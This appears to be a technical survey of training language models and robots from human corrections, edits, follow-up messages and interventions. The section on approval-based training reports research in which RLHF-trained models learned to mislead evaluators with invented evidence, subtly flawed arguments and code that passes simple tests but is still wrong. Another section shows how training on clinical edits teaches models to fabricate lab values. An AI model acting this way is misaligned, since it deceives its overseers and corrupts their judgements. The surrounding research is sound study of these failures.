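This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption in preference training. Even a user who improves drafts only slightly shows which of two texts is better, and enough comparisons can reveal the target. However, the bound on the number of edits contains the factor $1/\sigma'(V)^2$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function and $V$ limits how far training can move the model's probabilities. This factor is 16 when $V$ is 0 and about 23,000 when $V$ is 5, so the guarantee has little practical use unless the trained model stays close to the original.

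### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested fine-tuning and preference training on summarising articles and writing emails. They did not test the cost-based method because it was hard to implement. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user. The user's hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format, depended on the type of article. A "strong" user applied all of them in every edit, while a "weak" user applied a random subset.

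The training data contained 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails, collected separately for each kind of user. A strong user then edited 200 new drafts from each trained model. The table shows the average edit cost, which can exceed 1 because the edited text may be longer than the draft.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
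|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning on summaries worked much better with a strong user's edits than with a weak user's, as the theory predicts. With the weak user's edits, it worked hardly better than no training, though results varied widely across the three runs (a standard deviation of 0.19). Preference training on emails worked equally well with either user's edits, which also fits the theory.

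The theory does not explain why preference training made summaries worse than no training when the edits came from a strong user. One possible cause is that models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off these repetitions before scoring the summaries, but the training itself may still have gone wrong.

Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries, but it did much worse than preference training alone on emails with a weak user's edits. Misra and colleagues chose the relative weight of the losses by how well each model predicted held-out edits. They suspect this measure was a poor guide to edit cost. A team could instead measure edit cost directly on a small set of new drafts.

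The last method in the table uses a bandit algorithm to choose a model for each draft. The algorithm usually picks the model with the lowest average cost so far but sometimes tries the others. This method avoided the worst failures but gave users some worse drafts while it learned. The general pattern was the same when Llama 3.3 70B simulated the user in testing, but the experiments did not include human editors.

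### When the editor knows more than the model

None of the three signals is safe when an edit depends on information the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

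The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If it imitates the expert, it picks a box at random and then predicts that the prize is inside, because in all its data, choosing a box was reliable evidence of where the prize was. The correct prediction treats the model's own choice as an *intervention*, written $\text{do}(a)$, which gives no information about the hidden fact:

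$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid\text{do}(a))=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake a *self-delusion*, because the model takes its own guess as evidence about the world.

A clinician who adds new laboratory results to a drafted note is in the expert's position. Let $h$ be the hidden information and $q(y\mid x,h)$ the text that the clinician writes when they know it. A model that matches the edited notes perfectly will follow

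$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,h)$$

so it guesses the hidden information and writes as if the guess were true. For example, suppose clinicians add a potassium result to 40% of notes of some kind, and a quarter of those results are low. The model will report low potassium in 10% of its drafts, whoever the patient is. It may then recommend treatment, because in the training notes a low value always came from a real test.

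Preference training has the same problem, since it favours the version with the results over the version without them. The cost signal can even favour invention directly. If a draft omits the potassium result, the clinician has to add about five words, such as "Potassium was 3.1 this morning". If the model had invented a value of 4.0, the clinician would only have to change one word, and if the clinician didn't notice the error, the cost would be zero.

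The best remedy is to give the model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a hospital's laboratory system. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion matters less when the model observes enough to infer the hidden fact. This may be why hidden preferences did not cause the same problem in the work of Misra and colleagues, whose model could infer them from the type of article.

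Relabelling would help only partly. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised learning can teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions if the error signals are counterfactual, roughly meaning that they show what the expert would have done in the model's place. Labels written after the model's own text are such signals. They could teach the model not to rely on a number it made up earlier, but they would not stop it from making up the number, because the clinician's label at that point would still depend on the test result.

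### How training on clinical edits affected accuracy

Jeong and colleagues estimated that over 45% of edited clinical notes contain an ungrounded edit. A language model flagged such edits in 57% of the notes, which came from more than 50 specialties. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 notes and judged 80% of the flags to be correct, and multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. With so few notes reviewed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to just over half, and any ungrounded edits that the model missed would add to it.

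The real edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from the patients' earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary a clinician had written, so the medical facts it added came from clinicians.

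Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable, but the edits were very heavy. They lengthened one model's drafts (Qwen-2.5-7B) from an average of 107 words to 305, probably far more than a busy clinician would add. The later results may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary edits.

The table shows Jeong and colleagues' results from fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on the edited summaries. The overlap score measures how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the clinician's version, after removal of anything the earlier notes didn't support.

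| Training data | Overlap with clinicians' terms | Claims supported by earlier notes | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| All ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like clinicians' summaries but much less accurate. A team that measured only this overlap would have considered the training a success. The other two models also became significantly less grounded on all three of the study's measures, although one, Gemma-3-4B, lost less than 0.2 points of accuracy.

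The percentages understate the change, because training on all the edits also made the summaries about two and a half times as long. If the number of claims grows with length, each summary contained roughly six times as many unsupported claims as before training. Training without the ungrounded edits still doubled the length, so under the same assumption each summary contained more than twice as many.

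Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on summaries that clinicians had written without a draft, and groundedness fell for all three models on every measure, so editing itself did not cause the problem. We would expect this from Ortega and colleagues' argument, since the clinicians had the extra information in both cases. Paying experts to write demonstrations therefore does not prevent the problem unless they work only from the model's inputs.

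### Removing ungrounded edits

Jeong and colleagues' filter works on one change at a time, so the team can keep the useful parts of an edited note:

1. GPT-5.5 compares the draft with the edited version and splits the difference into *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that each have a single purpose.
2. It checks every edit that changes the medical content against the notes the model had.
3. The filter reverses the ungrounded edits. It deletes additions, restores deletions, and puts the draft's wording back where the clinician replaced it.
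4. GPT-5.5 repairs any broken sentences. Leaving out this step made little difference to the results.

The model's judgements about groundedness matched clinicians' judgements in 75% to 80% of the cases the researchers checked. The clinicians were unanimous on only about 64% of claims, so perfect agreement is probably impossible.

A filter with this accuracy can still help, because removing only some of the ungrounded edits brings part of the benefit. When Jeong and colleagues removed a random 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the edits flagged as ungrounded, accuracy rose at each step while the overlap with clinicians' terms barely changed. But random misses are easier to tolerate than misses that follow a pattern. If the filter never recognises ungrounded remarks about a patient's mood, for example, they all stay in the training data and the model can learn to make them.

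The choice of filtering model also matters. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the filter, it agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether to reverse an edit in about 82% of cases, and Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy score recovered only to 2.9. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it had also written the simulated edits.

A stricter filter also removed "personal" edits, which reflect one clinician's taste. The tagger's labels (personal or not) matched the nurse practitioners' in only 13 of 25 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. The practitioners often disagreed with each other too. Checking whether several editors make the same change would probably be a better way to separate taste from error.

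Nurse practitioners also compared the models' summaries for 10 hospital stays without knowing which model had written each summary. The table shows how well grounded the trained model's summaries were compared with the untrained model's.

| Training data | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits removed | 5 | 1 | 4 |

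These judgements support removing ungrounded edits, but ten cases are too few to show which filter is better.

Reversing an edit can restore an error that the clinician had corrected, and these scores may not capture that. Suppose a draft describes a patient as stable, and the clinician changes this to "deteriorating" after seeing the patient. The earlier notes don't support the change, so the filter restores "stable" and the model trains on a statement that the clinician rejected. It may be better to leave such passages out of the training loss, so that the model learns from neither version. Jeong and colleagues did not test this.

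Another option is to ask editors to mark information that the model could not have known. Editors know where the information came from, whereas a filter has to infer it. The marks would also show a team which missing inputs cause the most editing.

### Learning from follow-up messages

A follow-up such as "I said YES or NO only" supplies no target text. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead compare the probability of each token $y_i$ in the original answer with and without the user's message $o$ in the prompt:

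$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. If the follow-up makes a token less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training reduces the token's probability. If the follow-up makes it more likely, training increases it. This amounts to self-distillation with reverse KL, with the follow-up message in place of a reference solution.

They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations in WildFeedback, a collection chosen for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. The users were real people, unlike those in Misra and colleagues' experiments, but they were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than to the models being trained.

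Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on all five measures, which covered general helpfulness, instruction-following, difficult technical prompts, creative writing and knowledge. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, but lost 1.2 points on the technical prompts. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained at most 1.8 points on any measure. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest the method works best with models that can already use a follow-up message well.

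The choice of conversations also mattered. When Qwen3-8B trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 to 1.4 points, and it lost 0.6 points on the technical prompts. The lack of a large decline is still encouraging, because many messages in ordinary conversations contain no feedback.

Irrelevant replies probably do little harm because they hardly change how the model rates its earlier answer. In one example, the model drafted an email, the user then asked for the product of 27 and 4, and $A_i$ stayed close to zero throughout the email. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same in other examples with unrelated replies, though some tokens received slightly positive values, as if changing the subject were mild approval. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the method misreads a reply.

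Mistaken replies are more dangerous because they are relevant. Suppose a model correctly converts a log file's timestamps from UTC, and the user objects that the file already uses local time. If the model assigns the conversion a lower probability given the objection, training will make the conversion less likely.

Even a sceptical model would learn something from the wrong objection. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse an idealised model that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose such a model is 90% confident in its answer and expects users to object to 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. After an objection, its confidence falls to

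$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx69\%$$

so training would lower the probability of the right answer. Approving replies could balance this, but satisfied users often leave without writing anything, and a dataset selected for complaints contains few of them.

The prompt may make the model even more deferential, since it tells the model to use the user's later message to guide its answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish harmless signals from adversarial ones, and they suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt. To handle mistaken user replies, the prompt could warn that the user may be wrong and ask the model to check the objection against the evidence it has.

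The method can also change a model quickly. In a test with simulated users, Qwen3-4B learned to write in a concise, casual and beginner-friendly style. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Fast adaptation is useful for matters of taste, but the model might learn a user's false beliefs just as quickly. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, so the results may overstate how well the method would satisfy people.

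Some follow-up messages are not corrections. A user who asks for a more formal version of an email may have decided on the tone only after reading the draft. Training on that message could make the model more formal with users who don't want that, much as training on ungrounded edits makes a model add facts it has no source for. A team could reduce this risk by leaving out messages that only add new information, as *SWE-WhatIf* does when it counts pushback.

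Before any training, a team can test how its model treats mistaken replies. It would collect a few hundred answers it knows are right, write a plausible but wrong objection to each, and calculate $A_i$ for the tokens that contain the answer. Strongly negative values would show that the model gives in too easily. The team could then revise the prompt and repeat the test, adding a matching set of wrong answers with valid objections to check that the model still accepts valid objections.

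## Training a model to do better than its corrector

A model that matches its corrector exactly performs only as well as the corrector. If the corrector's errors are random slips, the model can do somewhat better with greedy decoding, which removes many of them by choosing the most likely output at each step. But if a reviewer always deletes a correct timestamp conversion, the model can't learn from the labels that the conversion was right. To learn to avoid this kind of error, it needs information about the consequences of actions, such as how much work remained afterward or whether the final tests passed.

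### Letting the corrector finish the task

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, changed DAgger so that the learner trains on what actions cost, not on which actions the corrector would choose. They call the method AggreVaTe, short for Aggregate Values to Imitate. After a first round in which the corrector does the task, each rollout produces one training example:

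1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step.
2. It tries some action there, which need not be the one it prefers.
3. The corrector takes over and finishes the task.
4. The system records the state, the action and the total cost from that step onwards.

These examples join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains to choose the actions with the lowest cost.

Suppose the coding agent has to find a function in a large codebase, and the goal is to finish the task in as few steps as possible. The reviewer usually reads the files in order.

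| Action the agent tries | Steps to finish, in three rollouts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Read the next file | 9, 14, 10 | 11 |
| Search for the function's name | 4, 6, 5 | 5 |

The reviewer would label this state "read the next file" every time under DAgger, but an agent trained with AggreVaTe learns to search, even though the reviewer would never have searched.

Costs also show which disagreements with the expert matter. Ross and Bagnell give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always steers straight ahead, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only minimises disagreement with the expert might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

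Let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the corrector $\pi_c$ finish. Handing over one decision at a time, as in the argument for DAgger's bound, gives an exact formula for the difference between a learner $\pi$ and its corrector:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_c)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\left[Q^c(s,\pi)-Q^c(s,\pi_c)\right]$$

If the agent faces one such search per task and otherwise acts like the reviewer, it finishes 6 steps sooner on average. If it also makes one mistake per task that takes the reviewer 2 steps to repair, it still finishes 4 steps sooner.

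Ross and Bagnell's guarantee is more cautious. With enough rounds and a no-regret training method,

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi_c)+H\,\epsilon_{\text{class}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is how much more the actions of the best available policy cost, on average, than the cheapest possible actions. This limits how far the learner can fall behind the corrector, but it doesn't promise that the learner will get ahead.

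AggreVaTe can also miss errors that the corrector would repeat. If the agent tries converting the timestamps, the reviewer who finishes the task deletes the conversion. The task fails whether or not the agent tried the conversion, so the agent can't learn from the costs that converting is right.

A corrector who is much more skilled than the learner causes a different problem. Ross and Bagnell describe a short road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safer one. An expert can drive the short road quickly, so it looks like the better choice, and the learner takes it and eventually falls off. Similarly, a senior programmer might finish an ambitious rewrite in ten steps, which would encourage an agent to start rewrites that it can't complete.

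The method also takes a lot of time when the corrector is a person, who has to finish a whole task to provide one number. If the learner tries actions at random, one version of the guarantee contains the factor $\sqrt{|A|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The factor is 1.4 for two actions but about 220 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A language-model version would therefore need to compare a few candidate turns instead of single tokens.

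### Letting the learner finish some of the time

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, used an algorithm called LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) to address the problem of a poor corrector. The learner acts up to some step, where the algorithm tries every available action. After each of these actions, the corrector finishes the task with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner does.

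This can reveal the error that AggreVaTe misses. Suppose a test checks the times, and the agent leaves a timestamp conversion in place when it finishes a task itself. With $\beta=0.5$, converting the timestamps passes the test in half of the runs and deleting the conversion never passes it, so the agent learns to convert.

The guarantee covers the average policy $\bar\pi$ over all the rounds:

$$\beta\big(J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi_c)\big)+(1-\beta)\,G\le H\delta$$

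Here $G$ adds up, over the steps, how much the policy could gain by changing its decision at that step alone, and $\delta$ measures how far training falls short of the best choices. $G$ is never negative. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and $H\delta=1$. If the learner only equals the corrector, $G$ is at most 2, so changing any single decision would help little. If the learner is 10 steps better than the corrector, $G$ can be as high as 12. So the learner is either about as good as the corrector and hard to improve by changing one decision, or much better than the corrector.

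The guarantee doesn't cover improvements that require changing several decisions at once. $\delta$ may not shrink to zero, since the best action when the corrector finishes can differ from the best action when the learner finishes. Chang and colleagues also prove that reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take on the order of $2^H$ updates in the worst case, which is about a million billion for 50 steps.

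The method worked well on dependency parsing, the task of finding the grammatical links between the words of a sentence. The correctors were three programs. One always led to the best reachable answer, one chose well only in obvious cases, and one chose arbitrary legal actions. The table shows the percentage of words the trained parser linked correctly.

| Corrector | Corrector finishes | Either may finish (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
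|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good in obvious cases | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Mixing the two barely hurt performance when the corrector was optimal and helped a lot when it was poor. But the learner was scored against an answer key that was always available during training. The last row therefore shows what a learner can achieve with a useless corrector and a perfect test, which is much easier than learning from a useless corrector alone.

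### Learning from when people step in

Many tasks have no automatic test, but a person's decision to take over is still some evidence of how well the model was doing. People can often recognise a mistake even if they would not correct it well. Learning from the decision to take over requires an assumption about when people step in, and researchers have made several different ones.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves that set. The method therefore treats an action as approved if the expert doesn't intervene. It learns a score for how bad each action is, keeping the score low for approved actions and high for those just before a takeover. It also learns to score the expert's own actions lower than the alternatives.

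When a model car learned to take a sharp corner, this method needed 311 steps of human control to produce a policy that avoided collisions. HG-DAgger, which trains only on the human's actions, needed 223, but the resulting policy steered more jerkily, probably because its training data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries.

The main difficulty is deciding how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15, a window based mainly on how far ahead the car planned. Zhu and colleagues' highway experiments showed that treating earlier steps as good can fail badly when people react late. In another of Spencer and colleagues' simulations, an expert that judged similar states inconsistently limited how well the learner could perform.

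*RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) relies even more heavily on timing. It gives the step before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to avoid interventions. The paper's example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid the situation.

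Experts can be better at judging actions than at performing them. Luo and colleagues assume that an expert usually steps in when the learner's action is worse than the expert's own by more than some margin. Under this assumption, the bound on the learner's shortfall depends on either the expert's actions or the policy behind the expert's judgement, whichever is better. DAgger's bound depends only on the expert's actions.

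In a simulated walking task, Luo and colleagues used a corrector that scored only about 20 on a scale where a strong policy scores 100. The learner reached 103 when a good value estimate decided when the corrector stepped in, and 19 when the timing was random. HG-DAgger reached 12. But in a hopping task, random timing still gave a score of 75 with an even weaker corrector, so informative timing can't explain all of the method's success. Real people also don't have a trained value estimate, and performance fell as Luo and colleagues made that estimate worse. In a test with a human operator, a robot arm inserted a peg in every trial after about 20 minutes of training.

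Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include what the person expects the robot to do. A person often has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare their own intended action $a_h$ with a prediction. With $Q$ now measuring value, so that higher is better, the probability that they step in is

$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a_h)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a)]-c\Big)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the person's idea of the robot's policy, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the person's action is worth 2 more than the expected one and the effort is 1, they step in 84% of the time. If the effort is 3, they do so only 16% of the time. Silence is thus weak evidence of approval when intervening is a lot of work.

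Korkmaz and Bıyık train the robot's policy and an estimate of $\hat\pi$ together, using steps with and without interventions. In a study with ten participants, their model predicted interventions better than a neural network without this structure. On a real robot, the method reached 80% success at fitting a block through a hole after 12 supervised attempts. They acknowledge that their model ignores the history of the attempt and assumes people understand the robot's policy accurately.

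These methods would treat the same takeover of a coding agent differently. Suppose the agent opens the wrong file at step 12 and the reviewer takes over at step 16. Expert intervention learning would label a fixed number of steps before 16 as bad, and might count step 12 as approved if that number were too small. RLIF would penalise step 15 and rely on reinforcement learning to trace the problem to an earlier step. MILE would infer that, until step 16, the reviewer did not expect to improve on the agent enough to justify the effort of taking over. None of these interpretations matches the finding that people step in when progress stalls.

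### Rewarding corrections without rewarding failure

Teegavarapu and colleagues, who made that finding, designed their Q-OIL algorithm to depend less on the quality of corrections. It trains the robot by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task and a small bonus $b$ for each action a human takes. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the human did, but the robot can still learn from the task reward that something else works better.

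The algorithm keeps two estimates of how valuable an action is. If an action earns task reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, where the policy would take action $a'$, the two estimates train towards

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{human action}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The policy learns to maximise the second, optimistic estimate, with a small additional incentive to imitate the human.

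The optimistic estimate adds the bonus for the current action but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task estimate. If a single estimate included both the bonuses and the task reward, the bonuses would also raise the value of the actions that led to the takeover. Suppose $b$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the robot gets stuck just before a ten-step takeover. Once the policy has learned to follow the human's actions, a single estimate would add about 0.95 in later bonuses to the value of the action that got the robot stuck. This is almost as much as the reward of 1 for finishing the task, so the robot could learn to get stuck.

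Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a 20-by-20 grid. With one estimate, the bonus spread to all the squares the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck before reaching the goal. With two estimates, the values rose towards the goal and the policy reached it. In simulated robot tasks, success with two estimates was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but success with one declined as the bonus grew.

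The bonus also matters less over time, because people step in less often as the robot improves. Interruptions might not decline if the person's error is systematic. The reviewer with the log files would keep interrupting however good the agent became, so the agent would keep getting bonuses for the wrong action. The task reward would have to be large enough to outweigh them.

On two simulated tasks supervised by four people, Q-OIL outperformed every baseline, and RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. On three tasks with a real robot arm, supervised by one person, Q-OIL had success rates 10–50% higher than the baselines' and required almost 30% less human effort.

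Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve large pretrained models that controlled two robot arms. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning plus imitation of the corrections.

| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success with the comparison | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% of 30 trials | 0% of 30 | 18% against 25% |
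| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% of 10 trials | 30% of 10 | 11% against 24% |

The difference on the backpack task is far too large to be due to chance in the test trials, but the difference on the coffee task could be. Each method seems to have been trained only once, so variation between training runs could have affected both results.

### Labelling every correction as good

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses corrections in another way. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe it in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a paper named after the company's model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Training alternates between collecting attempts and learning from them:

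1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with a person who can take over. Human raters judge whether each attempt succeeded.
2. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The system uses these predictions to calculate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better things went than expected.
4. The robot's model trains on all the data, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. In use, the input normally says "positive".

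If 100 steps seem to remain, and 10 steps later only 80 do, the robot has made 20 steps of progress in 10, so the advantage is +10. This method lets the model learn from poor actions without repeating them, unlike a filter that discards failures.

Human corrections are an exception and always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers often set the robot back, and this scheme would label those takeovers positive too. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, keeps the exception.

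The full method more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Corrections were not always necessary. On a simpler laundry task, two rounds of unassisted attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, also without corrections, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97% of attempts. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while practice improves details such as speed.

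A team could test the exception by training one model with the forced labels and another that labels corrections by their estimated advantage. The second model might not do better, because the estimates may be unreliable in the unusual states where people take over.

### Adding tests to corrections of language models

Lauffer and colleagues combined corrections with outcomes in a simple way in their 2025 coding experiment. They discarded any takeover whose final patch failed a unit test, so the learner imitated the corrector's successes rather than its average work.

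A filter like this could remove many human errors. Suppose 10% of reviewers' takeovers contain a wrong correction, and 70% of these fail the tests, compared with 20% of the others. The filter then keeps 75% of the takeovers and reduces the share with a wrong correction from 10% to 4%. But it can't recover the right action where every takeover contains the same error. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also found that filtering doesn't always help, perhaps because failed takeovers can still contain useful steps.

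When outcomes are known, the learner can also train on its own successful actions, as it did in the web-agent experiments with rollback. Those actions can include solutions the corrector would not have thought of. The correctors in all these experiments were models, so none of the experiments shows that a language model surpassed a fallible human corrector.

The ideas behind AggreVaTe and LOLS suggest a direct way to check a disputed correction to a coding agent. The team restores the sandbox to the disputed step, tries the agent's action and the reviewer's action separately, and has the agent finish the task many times after each. If the agent's action leads to passing tests 70% of the time and the reviewer's only 50%, about 90 runs of each would normally be enough to detect the difference. That would be far too much work for people but is feasible for a model. If the agent's action does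 prove better, the team could drop the correction or, following Amin and colleagues, keep it with a negative label.

The agent should do at least some of the finishing, since a reviewer might repeat the disputed error. But an action that only a skilled person can follow up will then score poorly, so a low score doesn't always mean that the reviewer was wrong. The tests also have to cover the disputed point. If none of them checks the times in the log files, converting and not converting will score equally well.

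### When the outcome is someone's approval

For many tasks, the only available measure of success is whether a person accepts the result. A model trained to imitate a fallible reviewer copies the reviewer's errors. Optimising for approval can be worse, because training then favours anything that reviewers accept, including errors they would never make themselves. Rewarding a model for avoiding interventions or for writing drafts that need little editing carries the same risk.

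Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains one model to predict people's judgements, then trains another to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Wen and colleagues applied it to two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs.

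They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training, without saying which was which. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

Two of the trained models answered questions. One had learned from judgements on the same kind of task and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. Correctness barely changed for either of them or for the programming model, but approval rose:

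| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41% before, 65% after |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 47% before, 70% after |
| Two simple tests per program | 14.3 points | 18 points more after training |

Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and people accept 90% of the right ones. If they accept 41% of the wrong answers before this training, 31% of the answers they approve are wrong. If they accept 65% after it, that share rises to 42%. A team that collected approved answers as training data would then get worse data after the training, even though people approved more of the model's answers.

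The evaluators' comments suggest that this happened because the question-answering models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to make consistent but subtly flawed arguments. The programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Training rewards whatever gets approval, so this could happen without the models intending it.

The models were small by current standards and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer models or more careful evaluators. The evidence for its direction is stronger, because it was the same under all three training signals and the general chatbot preferences came from a widely used source.

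The programming result also shows a risk of training on automatic tests. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but were still partly wrong. The full benchmark, which had an average of 34 tests per problem, showed that the programs had hardly improved.

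## Spending and auditing a budget of corrections

Automatic tests reduce the work of human reviewers but can't replace it, as the programs that passed only simple tests showed. Suppose the coding agent's team has 100 hours of reviewer time per round. At the same rates as before (ten minutes to read an attempt and two per corrected step), that is enough for 375 takeovers of three steps each. The team has to choose which attempts reviewers take over, whether any corrections need a second opinion, and how much time to reserve for checking the reviewers' work.

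### When to call a reviewer

In HG-DAgger, a person watches constantly and decides when to intervene. Other methods let the system call the corrector. SafeDAgger, an early example, trains a classifier to predict whether the learner's action would differ from the corrector's by more than a set amount. It returns control to the learner as soon as the predicted difference is small again, which produces many short interruptions.

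Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, kept SafeDAgger's rule for calling the corrector but changed the rule for handing back. While the corrector is acting, the system can compare the two actions directly and needs no prediction. LazyDAgger returns control only when the actual gap falls below a second, stricter threshold, so takeovers are fewer and longer. They measure the corrector's burden as

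$$B=L\,C+D$$

where $C$ is the number of switches of control, $D$ is the number of actions the corrector takes, and $L$ is the time one switch costs, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, and two takeovers of ten actions involve four. If a switch costs as much as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, although the corrector acts 20 times in both cases.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, with a program as the corrector, LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and used 88% fewer corrector actions than DAgger. In a separate test, a person supervised a real robot folding fabric, with no further training. Over ten trials, LazyDAgger's rules led to 21 switches and eight successes, compared with 53 switches and two successes for SafeDAgger's.

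A large gap between two actions doesn't always matter, since a robot arm can cross empty space in many ways. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the predicted gap with two other quantities. *Novelty* is how much the chosen action varies across several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. *Risk* is the estimated chance that the robot will not finish the task. The system calls the corrector when either is too high, and returns control to the robot when the risk is low and the actual gap is small.

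The team sets a budget instead of choosing the thresholds by hand. For a budget of 1% of steps, they set each threshold at the level that only 1% of the robot's past states exceeded. Because there are two thresholds, the total can approach 2%. In a simulated task of threading a ring onto a peg, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. At that combined rate, the 50-step coding agent would call a reviewer about once per attempt.

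| Method | Interventions per successful attempt | Human actions per successful attempt | Later success without help |
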